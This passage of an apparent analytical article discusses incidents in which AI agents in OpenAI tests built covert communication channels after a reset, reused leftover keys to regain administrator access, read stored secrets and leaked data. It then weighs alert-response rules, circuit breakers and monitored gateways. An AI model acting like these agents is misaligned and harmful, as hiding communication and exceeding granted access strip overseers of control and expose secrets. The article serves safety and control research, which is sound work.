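After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked some requests to the store and erased the old messages. A new board appeared about a day after tests resumed. This time the agents wrote their notes in folder names instead of inside files.

The models kept what they had learned after the messages were erased. The agents that started the new board ran a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication. The agents also still had a reason to look for help. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

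A better reset would have removed the impossible tasks or let agents report them without penalty. It would also have restarted a small group first and checked it for improvised channels before restarting the rest. OpenAI is now doing something similar by keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it uses smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards, much as a half-open breaker lets a few requests through.

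On 19 July, agents running a different model found tools and keys that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also cleaned the store and replaced the keys.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI has since changed what happens after a severe alert from its reasoning monitors, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary:

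1. The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour.
2. Staff investigate and may end the experiment immediately.
3. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The responders on 27 June apparently needed a reason to stop the run. The new rule would have made stopping the default, and they could hardly have justified continuing by calling the alert false, since they had traced it to the message board. But the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The company is now writing criteria for severe alerts, which include unauthorised coordination between agents.

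The half hour also reduces needless pauses. Suppose nine out of ten severe alerts are false and staff can clear six of those nine in time. They then pause the remaining four activities, one of which is a real fault, so p rises from 10% to 25%. A pause is then worthwhile if H is more than three times C, compared with nine times C if staff paused after every alert.

The rule would have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and if the system had paged staff at once, they would have had to clear it or pause the tests by about 12:33. They did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys, and took control of more of OpenAI's own systems.

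Half an hour is still too long once an attack is under way. On 11 July, the first data leaked from Hugging Face three minutes after an agent uploaded the file that caused it. A pause an hour later would have come before most agents joined the attack, which began to grow quickly at about 06:00. But agents had already obtained live credentials by then. Anthropic makes a similar point about existing institutions, which assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

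The system could instead block outside connections as soon as it raises a severe alert, and give staff the half hour to decide whether to stop the agents' other work. OpenAI's breaker currently depends on staff responding to an alert, but the company is building a way to end tests automatically if they don't, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

### Giving agents a channel that the operator can watch

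Anthropic's 1,000-agent team had permission to communicate. In the design Martin describes, each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access and could reach the shared database and code only through a gateway outside the sandboxes. The gateway also carried the agents' requests to the model.

A gateway like this is a natural place for a breaker because it can record which agent wrote or read each note, cut off one agent or all of them, and keep working even if an agent takes over its own sandbox. The team's offline monitor could add evidence of patterns that develop slowly, and the command classifier could stop an action in time.

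An approved channel may also make agents less likely to build a secret one, but the two cases aren't a fair test of this because the agents' tasks differed. Anthropic's agents shared one goal and were reproducing an existing proof, while many of OpenAI's agents had separate tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI also believes that training agents to use an approved collaboration tool taught them to look for other ways to communicate when the tool was switched off. Operators who provide a channel in some runs should therefore watch for improvised channels in the runs without one.
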